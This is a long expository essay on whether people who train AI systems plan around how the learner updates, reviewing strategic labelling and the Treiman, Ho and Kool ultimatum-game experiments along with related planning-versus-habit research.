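# Do People Plan with a Mental Model of How an AI Learns When They Train It?

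## What it would mean to plan with a model of the learner

Many AI systems learn their behaviour from people's responses rather than from rules written by a programmer. A worker labels whether photographs show a pedestrian, a user scores a chatbot's answer, or a listener rates a song, and an algorithm adjusts its later output to fit those responses better. Some of these people know they are training something and are paid for it, while others just want to hear better songs. All of them could consider how their response now will change what the algorithm does later, but it is far from obvious that they do.

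Here, the learner is the algorithm or the agent it controls, and the teacher is the person whose responses it learns from, whether or not that person means to teach. A label is any response the learner takes as training data, such as a category, a rating, an accept or reject decision, or a like.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems do what people intend, describes the standard case with a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an item and y is its label. A model with adjustable numbers θ, called parameters, produces a prediction f(x; θ) for each item. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and training changes θ to reduce the loss. Suppose a spam filter gives a message a score of 0.3, where 1 means certainly spam, and a user marks the message as spam. The squared error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score,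 say to 0.4, which lowers the error to 0.36. Because the same parameters score every other message, the scores of messages the user has never seen change too.

People also teach by rewarding a system, demonstrating a task or comparing two outputs, and "label" covers all of these here. Teaching can also happen during use. *Talking Back* (2025), a paper on how people and interactive AI systems communicate, describes systems that prompt the user to label items the algorithm has low confidence about. It also describes a database tool whose user responds to a wrong query by adding more positive or negative examples until the tool produces a better one. Someone teaching this way sees the effects of their labels, and so has both a reason and a chance to think ahead.

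Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) point out in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* that systems that learn from human behaviour are built on the assumption that people supply unbiased data. A teacher who picks labels for their effect on the learner breaks that assumption, and the learner has no direct way to detect this.

### Belief, simulation, choice

Planning with a model of the learner has three parts. First, the teacher holds a belief about the update rule, the procedure by which the learner changes after a label. Second, the teacher uses that belief to run a forward simulation of what the learner would later do after each available label. Third, the teacher gives the label with the best result. A person can do some of these without the others. Someone may know how a recommender works but not use that knowledge while rating, or may foresee what a rating will do and still give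 the honest one.

For a single label the whole thing fits in a line:

choose the label y that maximises V(U(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the learner's present state, x is the item, U is the update rule as the teacher believes it to be, and V is the value the teacher puts on the resulting learner. U doesn't have to be right. The true update rule of a large neural network adjusts an enormous number of parameters at once, and nobody computes it in their head, so any U that a person uses is a simplification. Often it is a folk theory of the algorithm, put together from experience and hearsay.

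Suppose a music service averages a listener's ratings for each genre and recommends a genre when its average is 2.5 or higher. One listener has given four jazz tracks an average of 2 out of 5, but she would like the service to start recommending jazz. She thinks the next jazz track deserves a 4. If she truthfully rates it 4, her average becomes (8 + 4) / 5 = 2.4, and the service still doesn't recommend jazz. If she rates it 5, her average becomes (8 + 5) / 5 = 2.6, and the service starts recommending jazz. The 5 is a strategic label, meaning one that departs from her real opinion in order to change what the learner does, and only a listener who plans has a reason to give it.

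The example also shows that the best rating depends heavily on U. If she believes the service looks only at the latest rating, a 4 is enough, so planning leads her to the truthful label. If she thinks it uses the median of her ratings and the earlier four were all 2s, no single rating will help, so she may as well be honest. She has planned in both cases, but an observer who sees only the 4 couldn't tell.

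A more realistic formula would include the immediate reward or penalty that a label often brings, such as money in an experiment or discomfort at misreporting one's opinion. If r(x, y) is that reward or penalty, the teacher maximises r(x, y) + V(U(θ, x, y)). The teacher may also be unsure how the learner updates. For example, the listener might value jazz recommendations at 1, lose 0.5 by giving a false rating, and not know whether the service averages her ratings or uses only the latest one. The 5 helps her only if the service averages, so she gives it when she thinks the chance of averaging is above one half, and otherwise rates truthfully.

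The other addition is time. If she gives an honest 4 now and another honest 4 to the next track, the average becomes 16 / 6, about 2.67, and the jazz arrives one track later without any misreporting. Teaching then means planning a sequence of ratings, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Ten tracks with five possible ratings each allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences. People cannot search them all. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews several shortcuts, including one in which a person simulates a few steps and then relies on habit to judge how good the resulting position is. A listener who simulates one rating and then trusts that "a higher average is better" would be planning in this modest sense, which is probably the most anyone should expect.

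### Planning against habit

Psychologists contrast planning, or model-based choice, with habit, which they relate to model-free choice. Someone who plans simulates the consequences of each action and chooses the best one, while someone acting from habit repeats what worked before without predicting anything. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) point out in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that a habit continues after the person stops wanting its result. For example, a listener who still gives every saxophone solo five stars after tiring of jazz is not planning, even if she was when she started.

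They study how people influence other people, so applying their work to algorithms is an extension, but their distinction between predicting a mind and changing it matters a good deal here. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a food truck that is in the south lot, but he believes it is in the north lot. He uses the south door only when he knows the truck is in the south lot, so his choice of door predicts where he will go. Urging him through the south door would still not get him to the truck, because he would walk around the building to the north lot. Telling him to look out of the south window would work, because he would see the truck and change his belief. Similarly, a listener may have noticed that jazz comes up on Sunday mornings, and predict it fairly well, without knowing what her ratings have to do with it. To plan how to change what she hears, she would also need a model of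 what causes it.

Experiments distinguish people who plan from people who act on habit by creating situations in which the two choose differently. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026) had people sail between treasure islands in boats. Each boat went to its usual island on 80% of trips and to another island on the rest. If a boat strays to a rich island, someone acting on habit tends to take the same boat again because it led to treasure, while a planner takes the other boat because it usually goes to that island.

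People seem to plan more when planning helps them choose better. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) reports two experiments in which people planned more when planning gave more accurate choices than habit did, especially when the rewards were larger. When planning was no more accurate than habit, larger rewards did not change how much people planned.

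People can also pick this up without any announcement of the stakes. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, gave 140 students a game with two pairs of spaceships. In each pair one ship flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the planets' rewards drifted over time. A player who plans and has just done well on the red planet will pick the red-bound ship from either pair, whereas habit attaches the reward to the particular ship. For 125 rounds half of the students mostly saw the pairs alternate, which makes planning useful, and the rest mostly saw the same pair come back. Then everybody played the same evenly mixed test. The researchers fitted each student's choices in the test with a blend of the two strategies,

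Q = w · Q(planning) + (1 − w) · Q(habit),

where Q is the value that the student attaches to a ship and w is the weight on planning. The average w was 0.79 in the group that had seen the pairs alternate and 0.67 in the other. A simpler regression on the choices themselves did not show the difference between the groups, so the result leans on the fitted model. It does fit with the earlier experiments.

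Ho and colleagues argue that people plan mainly when a goal is new or the constraints have changed, and rely on habit when little has changed. If people who teach AI behave the same way, a worker on the three-hundredth image of a shift, whose pay does not depend on how the system turns out, would probably plan little. Someone whose feed has just filled up with things they dislike would probably plan more.

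### Thinking hard with the wrong model

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes how researchers came to formalise an older contrast between intuition, which is fast and automatic, and deliberation, which is slow and takes effort. They treated the fast system as model-free and the slow one as model-based. The pairing is partly right, since planning in an unfamiliar task slows people down, and they do it less well when they have other things on their minds.

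With practice, planning depends less on spare attention. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015), people made planned choices while keeping track of numbers on the screen. On the first day, the extra task lowered the weight on planning by 0.12. A second group practised the choices alone for two days, and the extra task made no detectable difference when it was added on the third. The groups had only 22 and 23 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the first group also planned better during the extra task with each day of training. A listener who has gamed her music service for years might give the strategic 5 without pausing to think.

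People can also deliberate without planning well. A listener can think hard about what rating a track deserves and never consider the algorithm. Or she can reason carefully about the algorithm but misunderstand it, like the listener above who believes that only the latest rating counts.

People form wrong models even of laboratory games with very few rules. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that fuller instructions led people to choose almost entirely by planning in a game where earlier studies had seen a mixture of planning and habit. In their summary of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they argue that people who plan with a mistaken model of the game can easily appear to be acting partly from habit, and that such mistaken models are common. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022)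 state a related conclusion in their title, *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*.

*A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (2022) describes a case from outside the laboratory, in which data workers labelled images frame by frame and treated the tool and its algorithms like children, on a principle of "six-year-old kid training". When the labelling box began to move more smoothly between frames, one worker concluded that the tool had learned from her group's output, but the improvement came from a software update unrelated to their labels. The workers took a more active part in the task because of what they felt they were achieving, so their effort rested on a false belief about the learner. That belief may not have changed their labels, since a person can work harder for a system's sake and still label every image as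 before.

It is therefore risky to infer whether people use a model of the learner from whether they train it intuitively or deliberately. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond Dichotomies in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against mapping such contrasts onto each other too confidently. A finding that people train an AI intuitively is evidence about their speed and effort, but they may still be relying on a well-practised model of the learner.

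### Signs of planning

Researchers can't observe planning directly, so they infer it from people's choices, as Kuperwajs and colleagues stress. When a person teaches an AI, there are five signs of planning to look for.

1. Labels change when the teacher hears of a different update rule. This is the most direct test, because the track, the listener's taste and her honest opinion all stay put while U changes. If she gives a 5 when told that the service averages and a 4 when told that it uses the latest rating, some version of the rule has entered into her choice.

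2. Labels depend on who will meet the trained system. This tests V. A selfish planner should lose interest in shaping a learner that only strangers will use. A generous planner might not, so labels that stay the same do not rule planning out. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, built a study around the question of whether people go on shaping an AI when doing so brings them no benefit.

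3. Labels depart from the truth where a departure helps, and only there. In the jazz example, with whole-star ratings, a listener who looks one step ahead has a use for the 5 only when her earlier ratings add up to exactly 8. At 9 an honest 4 is enough, and at 7 even a 5 falls short. A listener who simply likes handing out fives will do it at any total.

4. Labels go back to normal when training stops. Once the learner has stopped learning, U leaves θ as it was and no label has any further effect.

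5. Labels suffer under time pressure, or when the teacher has a second task to do.

These tests are not equally good. Given what Economides and colleagues found, time pressure may not affect practised planners, and it impairs plenty of thinking that has nothing to do with a learner. Whether people return to normal once training stops is also ambiguous evidence. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, people changed how they bargained over small sums to instil routines in an AI. WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' own university, reports that the change persisted after participants heard that their decisions no longer trained anything. This looks like habit, but people turn plans into habits by repeating them, so the persistence is weak evidence of how the behaviour began.

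Any single sign can also suggest planning where there is none. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that strategies without planning can produce choices that look planned under certain conditions. The case for planning is much stronger when the same people show several signs.

### What else could produce the same labels

The simplest alternative to planning with a model of the learner is truthful labelling, in which the teacher reports what they think without considering the learner. An honest label is very often also the most useful one, so most ordinary labelling cannot show which of the two a teacher is doing. An experimenter has to construct cases, like the jazz track, in which the honest label is not the most useful one.

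Social norms are harder to rule out. A person may reject an unfair offer in front of an AI because that is the norm, without thinking about what the AI will learn. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* sets out the idea that people carry intuitive responses from daily life into anonymous one-off laboratory games, where they no longer fit. The evidence that such intuitions make people more cooperative is shaky, though. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* tested for the effect in four experiments and did not find it. Response speed is therefore weak evidence of whether a person is following a norm or planning.

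Habits from teaching humans are also hard to distinguish from planning. Adults have years of practice at praising effort, repeating the important bits and starting with easy cases, and they readily see a child in a piece of software, as the data workers did with their six-year-old. Someone who praises the learner out of habit isn't planning, but someone who praises it because they believe it responds to encouragement as a child would is planning with a U based on how humans learn. Convincing both people that the learner works differently would tell them apart, because only the planner would change how they teach.

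Experimenter demand occurs when participants do what they think the researcher wants to see. Telling people that they are training an AI can encourage them to behave differently, and telling them about a new update rule hints that the rule should matter. A better design tells everyone about the training and varies a detail whose implications are not obvious. For instance, lowering the jazz threshold from 2.5 to 2.3 makes the honest rating of 4 sufficient. Participants who want to please the researcher cannot tell that the expected answer has moved from 5 to 4 unless they first work out how each rating would affect the average.

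## How people bargain when they know an AI is learning from them

The ultimatum game is a standard economics experiment on how much people care about fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, either accepts the split and both get their shares, or rejects it and neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Real responders tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, giving up money to leave the proposer with nothing.

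Treiman and colleagues (2023) cite a prominent explanation for why people reject low offers. Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) argue that low offers make people angry and that angry people want to punish. Other researchers have proposed different explanations. If anger is the reason, the responder rejects the offer to punish the proposer for making it, and needn't expect any good to come of the rejection.

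Experimenters often try to prevent responders from basing their decisions on how they might affect later offers. In *Decoding social decisions from movement kinematics*, the researchers told responders that proposers would not hear of their decisions until the game was over. When the same two people play repeatedly, a responder can build a reputation for toughness by rejecting low offers, and may get better ones later. Responders have this motive again when an AI learns from them, because each decision becomes a label. Rejecting $2 now might lead to better proposals next time, for the responder or for somebody else.

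Hardt and colleagues (2016) developed a theory of how people behave when they can pay to alter the data an algorithm learns from. Such theories assume that people respond to the algorithm optimally, and Treiman and colleagues wanted to see what people do in practice. Twitter users had already deliberately trained Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to be offensive.

### Two experiments with a $10 split

For the first experiment, Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They dropped four who had reloaded the page and been assigned to both versions, which left 110 people who trained an AI and 103 who did not. Everyone was told that they could take part in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. The training group was also told that their responses would train an AI they would meet in that session.

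Each person played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with an AI partner and 12 with a human partner from a separate experiment. The screen showed an icon of the partner for two seconds, then the offer for two more, in the form "I get $6 and you get $4". People could then take as long as they liked to press a key. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair. In the training group, a webcam icon appeared in every round, at first with the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group didn't see the webcam icon.

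The training group rejected more of the unfair offers (p = 0.01, meaning a gap this large would turn up about one time in a hundred if training made no difference). The groups did not differ detectably on fair offers. The researchers also fitted a model that predicted each choice from the size of the offer, the partner and the group. It showed no clear overall difference between the groups (p = 0.064), but the training group's choices depended more on the size of the offer (p = 0.0018). Taken alone, this is decent evidence of a fairly small effect.

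The second experiment gave stronger evidence. It had the same rounds and the same two groups, with 127 people training an AI they would face themselves and 101 in the control group. A new third group of 107 people trained an AI that only other participants would face.

The table shows how much the groups differed in how often they accepted offers. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary, and are approximate values calculated from the t statistics and group sizes.

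| Comparison | Unfair offers ($1–$3) | Fair offers ($4–$6) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training against control | 0.36 (t = 2.62, p = 0.01) | 0.08 (t = −0.55, p = 0.58) |
| Experiment 2: training for self against control | 0.62 (t = 4.67, p < 0.001) | 0.47 (t = 3.55, p < 0.001) |
| Experiment 2: training for others against control | 0.69 (t = 4.99, p < 0.001) | 0.29 (t = 2.08, p = 0.04) |
| Experiment 2: self against others | 0.05 (t = −0.39, p = 0.69) | 0.18 (t = 1.34, p = 0.18) |

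People who trained an AI for strangers rejected about as many unfair offers as people who trained one for themselves. With samples of this size, the true difference could still be as large as about 0.3 standard deviations, which is nearly half the size of the training effect.

This time the training groups also accepted fewer of the fair offers, which Treiman and colleagues attribute to the $4 offers. The control group accepted $4 more often than either training group did, but all the groups accepted $5 and $6 at similar rates. In the first experiment, the groups had not differed at $4.

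Whether the offer came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference in either experiment. This is a little surprising, because most earlier studies found that people accept more unfair offers from computers than from humans. It also contrasts with *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, which found that people made choices that lowered payoffs more often with an AI partner than with a human one in all five games tested. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their plain outline of a human head stirred little feeling, or that people were less engaged online. The result doesn't count for or against planning, because the training notice appeared with both kinds of partner. A responder who wanted to teach the AI had as much reason to reject a $2 offer from a human as from an AI.

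### What a rejection cost, and what it might buy

The experimenters drew one round at random at the end and based the bonus on it. Participants received 5% of their earnings from that round in the first session, and the researchers promised 15% in the follow-up. Someone who rejects $3 in the first session therefore loses 15 cents if that round is drawn. In the follow-up, an AI that offers $5 instead of $3 in the drawn round raises the bonus by 30 cents, from 45 to 75.

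Each round had a 1 in 24 chance of counting, so rejecting one $3 offer cost about 0.6 cents on average. If each of the six amounts came up four times, someone who accepted everything could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents, and someone who rejected every unfair offer could expect 12.5 cents. Rejecting every unfair offer therefore cost an average of 5 cents over the whole session, compared with basic pay of about 85 cents for six minutes' work. Treiman and colleagues wonder whether people would be as generous with more at stake, because responders in other studies accepted more unfair offers when the sums were larger.

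A selfish planner could easily find this a good deal. If half of the follow-up rounds were also with the AI, moving it from $3 to $5 would be worth 15 cents on average, so paying 5 cents makes sense for anyone who sees a better than one-in-three chance of both changing the AI and returning for the follow-up. But if the AI learned from all 110 people in the training group together, each person's choices would make up less than 1% of its data, and a selfish planner would do better to take the money and leave the teaching to the others.

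A planner who cares about fairness would reject the same offers for a different reason, giving up the 5 cents so that the AI would treat people better afterwards.

People might also reject insulting offers because they feel watched. The software records key presses, but its symbol is a webcam, and seeing it in every round may lead people to act as they would like others to see them. They could do this without any belief about the update rule or any thought about what the AI will do later. Neither experiment had a group that saw the webcam without hearing about training, so the comparison with the control group cannot separate the effect of feeling watched from that of trying to train the AI.

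The second experiment does count against selfish planning, since a selfish person has no reason to pay to train an AI that only strangers will meet. But Treiman and colleagues raise one possible selfish motive: people may have trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others were doing the same for them. They propose running the experiment without a follow-up session, so that participants could not expect to benefit from an AI trained by someone else.

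TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a variant of the game that comes close to this test. The researchers told people that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI they were training. People still rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and the results were very similar to those from the other versions. The 2023 paper does not include this variant and TRIADS gives no figures for it, so it deserves less weight. If the result holds up, it is hard to explain with either kind of planner. A fair-minded planner would have to care whether the AI was fair even if it never dealt with anyone, or imagine that the researchers would later use it elsewhere.

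Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, seems to have become less sure that people were planning. He told TRIADS that participants in the first experiment weighed the consequences and concluded that "it's worth it to give up a little bit of money now". In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU article about the 2024 paper, he said that the experiment might just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that "they may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

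*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), a newer study, suggests that knowing about the training isn't always enough to change how people bargain. The researchers' laboratory, the CDM Lab, lists the paper as submitted for publication. It reports two further experiments with the ultimatum game. The first varied whether people could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people who had the choice agreed to the training, and most chose not to read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

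People who agreed without reading the text did not bargain harder, though they should have if the mere thought of a recording machine were enough. This fits planning better, since someone who has never considered what the AI will do with their choices cannot plan around it. But people decided for themselves whether to read. The readers may already have been more conscientious or cared more about fairness, and might have bargained differently whatever the text contained. In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared a brief text with a detailed one and found similar reading times and changes in behaviour. Either the extra detail added nothing that would alter a plan, or people took away only the gist, that their answers would shape how an AI treats somebody.

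### After the training stopped

In each of the five studies in the 2024 paper by Treiman and colleagues, people who believed they were training an AI proposer changed their choices to make its proposals fairer, whether or not they stood to benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU.

These five experiments may include the two from 2023, so five is a safer total than seven. The game and the conditions match, and the earlier participants could expect a follow-up session, whose results Treiman and colleagues left out of the 2023 paper. The later paper includes such a session. The CDM Lab lists the two papers as separate publications, but researchers often present their first experiments at a conference and then include them in a longer journal article. Nothing confirms the overlap. All five experiments also come from one research group using one game, which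 limits how much confidence their agreement justifies.

The new finding in 2024 was that people who had trained an AI in the first session kept bargaining in the same altered way in the second, even though the researchers had told them that their responses would not train any AI this time. Treiman and colleagues conclude that this behaviour had become habitual.

This is hard to explain as planning in the moment, because a rejection could no longer teach the AI anything. If the second session paid the 15% that the researchers had promised in 2023, rejecting $3 in a round drawn for payment cost 45 cents instead of 15, yet people kept rejecting offers.

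Habit fits better, but two dozen key presses are not much practice, and people probably had time to forget them between sessions. They may instead have come away from a session of deciding what an AI ought to offer with a stricter view of what is fair. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an experiment in which people responded to ultimatum offers before and after learning about another person's preferences, and concludes that a dislike of unequal splits can be taught in this way. If training an AI has a similar effect on the trainer, then the rejections in the second session were honest reactions to offers that now seemed worse, rather than habits or plans.

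Asking people after the first session how fair they find a $3 offer would be a fairly easy way to tell whether their standards had shifted or they had formed a habit of rejecting such offers. If the trainers rated the offer the same as the control group did but kept rejecting it, habit would be the better explanation.

There are also more mundane explanations. Some people may not have believed that the training was over. Returning was optional, so the trainers who came back may have been the ones who cared most about fairness. And if the AI in the second session was the one they had trained, as they were told in the 2023 instructions, they had already given up money to teach it to make fair offers, which could make a $2 offer from it more annoying than before.

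Even a pure habit could have begun as a plan. Someone might have worked out a policy of rejecting every offer under $4 in the first few rounds, then followed it without thinking about it again.

### What the participants thought the AI would learn

The largest gap in this work is that the researchers never told participants how the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that the experiment relied critically on how participants thought the AI would use their data. They mention that it could learn to maximise its own earnings, minimise the participant's earnings, or make fair offers. A participant who was planning how to train the AI should act quite differently in each case.

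The fair learner is the simple case. The planner rejects whatever she considers unfair and accepts the rest, and the AI learns what she considers unfair.

With an AI that learns to minimise her earnings, rejecting an offer works against her because it leaves her with nothing, which is the outcome the AI is learning to bring about. She should accept every offer, and so end up with at least a dollar.

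The AI that maximises its own earnings takes a little arithmetic. Suppose it learns from one responder only. If it offers her x dollars, it can expect to earn

(10 − x) · p(x)

where p(x) is the share of such offers that she accepted in training. Say she rejects every unfair offer and accepts every fair one. The AI then expects $6 from offering $4 and only $5 from offering $5, so it learns to offer $4. To get $5 out of it, she has to reject one of her four $4 offers as well. That brings p(4) down to 3/4 and the AI's expected earnings from a $4 offer down to $4.50. On the other hand, she doesn't need to reject all of the lower offers. Rejecting two of the four at each of $1, $2 and $3 is enough to make every one of them worth less than $5 to the AI. Her seven rejections cost her about 3.3 cents on average, compared with 5 cents for rejecting all twelve unfair offers, and they teach the AI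 to offer a dollar more.

So a planner who believed this would give mixed answers to the same amount and would turn down some $4 offers. Someone applying a fairness standard would tend to accept all offers above a certain amount and reject the rest. The drop in acceptance at $4 in the second experiment could come from this kind of planning or from a somewhat stricter standard of fairness, and it did not appear in the first experiment. The data are online, so anyone could check how consistently each person answered each amount, but this would not be a clean test because careless people also give mixed answers.

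Treiman and colleagues do not report asking their 2023 participants what they thought the AI would learn. According to WashU, the researchers also did not ask about specific motivations or strategies in the five studies of the 2024 paper. It is therefore unknown whether a typical participant had a model of the AI in mind, or which one. There is some reason to think that such models would matter. Treiman and colleagues cite Russo, Duradoni and Guazzini (2021), who found that people offered more money to an AI programmed to maximise its profits than to a bot that acted at random. Treiman and colleagues expect participants to adjust in a similar way if they learn how an AI will use their choices, and guess that people would become more punitive towards an AI that pursued its own reward.

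Researchers can avoid the problem by building the rule into the game. In *Aberrant neural computation of social controllability in nicotine-dependent humans*, people responded to simulated partners who proposed splits of $20, starting with an offer of $5. In one block, rejecting an offer raised the next one by $0, $1 or $2 with equal chance, and accepting lowered it by the same amounts. Rejecting $5 therefore costs $5 now but makes the next offer $2 higher, on average, than accepting would have. That difference lasts as long as offers stay below their $9 ceiling, so accepting three later offers more than repays the loss. In another block, offers were random and rejecting one did not affect later offers.

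Participants had to discover the rule by playing. The researchers knew it, so they could work out when rejecting an offer earns more in the long run, and the random block shows how often the same person rejects when doing so has no effect on later offers. The AI training experiments have no such benchmark. When the AI learns to propose, a responder who is planning ahead and one who is angry mostly make the same choices, which is why Treiman and colleagues used an AI that learns to respond in 2025.

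## Whether the change in bargaining is planned or intuitive

When the bargaining results came out in August 2024, Lauren Treiman, one of the researchers, told WashU that participants "seemed to have a motivation to train AI for fairness", which would be a form of planning. Another researcher, Wouter Kool, doubted in the same article that they were thinking about future consequences and suggested that they "could just be taking the easy way out". The experiments couldn't tell which explanation was right.

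WashU reported that Treiman was already running follow-up experiments on people's motivations and strategies. In June 2025, Treiman and colleagues presented *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, which describes three experiments with an AI that learns to respond to offers instead of making them.

### An AI that learns to respond

Participants again decided whether to accept or reject splits of money. Some were told that they were training an AI to take over this role in a follow-up session, where it would respond to proposals from either them or other participants. The rest were told nothing about training.

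If a participant accepts $2 out of $10, she earns $2 and trains an AI that accepts $2. In the follow-up session, she can offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejects the $2, she earns nothing now and trains an AI that will turn down the same offer from her. The table adds up one round from each session, assuming that the AI copies her exactly and that she accepts offers of $4 or more.

| Her response to a $2 offer | Total if she later offers the AI $2 | Total if she later offers the AI $4 |
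|---|---|---|
| Accept | $2 + $8 = $10 | $2 + $6 = $8 |
| Reject | $0 + $0 = $0 | $0 + $6 = $6 |

Accepting leaves her better off whatever she offers later. She can make at most $10 after accepting and $6 after rejecting. At the 2023 bonus rates, rejecting would cost her 10 cents now and 30 cents later if those rounds were drawn.

A selfish planner only has to notice that the AI will treat her offers the way she treated other people's offers. Unlike in the earlier experiments, she has no present loss to weigh against a later gain.

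She also has to be consistent. An AI trained on many rounds would probably learn how often she accepts each amount. If she accepts $2 with probability p, offering $2 earns the AI $8p on average, while offering $4 earns it a safe $6. The low offer is better only if p is above 3/4. If $2 comes up four times in the first session, a single rejection eliminates the advantage.

### What the rejections count against

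Treiman and colleagues found that people rejected unfair offers when training this AI, and concluded that these people were more inclined to rely on intuition. The result is good evidence against selfish planning. A selfish person who understood the game would accept every offer, even if only strangers would face the AI, because accepting still earns money now. Hoping that strangers will return the favour doesn't give her a reason to reject either, because the favour she would want from them here is an AI that accepts her low offers.

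The result also counts against the idea that people plan to benefit those who will deal with the AI. Rejecting $2 now teaches the AI to reject such offers later, which costs the proposer $8, and the other $2 presumably goes to nobody. Someone who only wanted people to do well out of the AI would train it to accept every offer.

The further inference that the change is intuitive is less secure. Treiman and colleagues contrast intuitive changes driven by social norms with deliberate changes aimed at personal gain. But a person can also deliberate about a norm. She may think an AI should refuse greedy offers, foresee that it will copy her, and reject an offer of $2 for that reason. In the terms used earlier, she has a correct U and does the forward simulation, but her V rewards the AI for upholding a standard, regardless of the effect on anyone's earnings.

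People planning for a different goal would also reject low offers. Some participants may have taken "training an AI to respond" as an instruction to produce a good bargainer. A reputation for toughness can bring better offers, so a trainer who sides with the AI has a reason to teach it to refuse $2. This reason is weakest when the trainer will be the one making the offers, though people sometimes try to do a task well at their own expense.

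A participant could also reject an offer because she has misunderstood the roles. If she thinks the AI is learning what to offer her, rejecting $2 is a sensible selfish plan, as it was in the earlier experiments. She would be planning with a mistaken model, and her choices would look the same as those of someone who never thought about the AI.

The future gain from accepting also depends on what she expects to offer in the follow-up. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* reports that proposers commonly offer 40–50% of the total. Someone who already intends to offer $4 or $5 gains nothing from an AI that accepts $2, so a rejection costs her $2 now and nothing later. She could correctly foresee how her choice will affect the AI and still treat the current offer as an ordinary ultimatum game, in which many people reject $2.

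Two comparisons would help show whether the change is planned or intuitive, but the abstract gives no figures for the control group and mentions no difference between people who would face the AI themselves and people who trained it for others.

If the training group rejected unfair offers about as often as the control group, people may have ignored the training. If the training group rejected them more often, as in the earlier experiments, intuition is only part of the explanation, because hearing about the training must have strengthened that intuition. It might have reminded people of a fairness norm or made them feel watched. If the training group rejected fewer offers than the control group but still rejected many, some people in it had probably worked out the payoffs.

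Comparing training for oneself with training for others can help distinguish planning from intuition. Someone who will make all the proposals can bring about fair splits by offering them, so she doesn't need the AI to refuse anything. When strangers will make the proposals, she can influence the splits only through the AI's refusals. A person planning for fairness therefore has more reason to reject offers when training for others, whereas a person following a norm without thinking ahead has the same reason in both cases. Equal rejection rates would favour the norm explanation, although a planner who wants the AI itself to have fair standards might also treat the two cases alike.

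In their later work, *Opting In?*, Treiman and colleagues found that bargaining changed only among people who had read how their data would be used. This doesn't fit easily with a purely intuitive account, since a reflex wouldn't obviously depend on reading that information. But the change could still be a reflex if the text reminded readers of fairness.

### Giving up money because an AI has made a prediction

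In experiments from 2026, people gave up a guaranteed reward when they heard that an AI had predicted their choice, although the AI learned nothing from what they did. This gives a reason to doubt the assumption, shared by all of the explanations above, that the learning matters in some way, even if only as a reminder.

The experiments use Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the usual version, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already predicted your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted you would take that box alone.

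The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the closed box alone. The argument for taking only the closed box is that nearly everyone who does so finds a million dollars in it, while nearly everyone who takes both finds it empty. Philosophers call the first argument causal reasoning because it depends only on what the choice can bring about, and the second evidential reasoning because it relies on the choice as evidence of what the predictor did.

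Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a small version of Newcomb's problem for real money. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed and that no choice could change them, but not how accurate the AI was. There was actually no prediction, because the researchers had programmed the outcome.

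In the comparison groups, a random wheel or generator determined what went into Box B, so taking only Box B meant giving up $1 for nothing. The table shows how many people took only Box B, along with the matching choices in a study of hypothetical situations.

| Study | No predictor | AI predictor | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| Study 2 (601 people), no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
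| Study 2, after interacting with the system | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Study 3 (303 people), hypothetical situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Across the two studies with real money, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). This is a large effect, equal to about 0.67 standard deviations by a common conversion, and roughly the size of the largest training effect on unfair offers in the 2023 bargaining experiments. The comparison is rough because giving up the dollar was a single choice, while the bargaining result is an average over many rounds. The stakes were also higher with the dollar, which was a third of the $3 basic pay, whereas the rejections in 2023 cost people a few cents.

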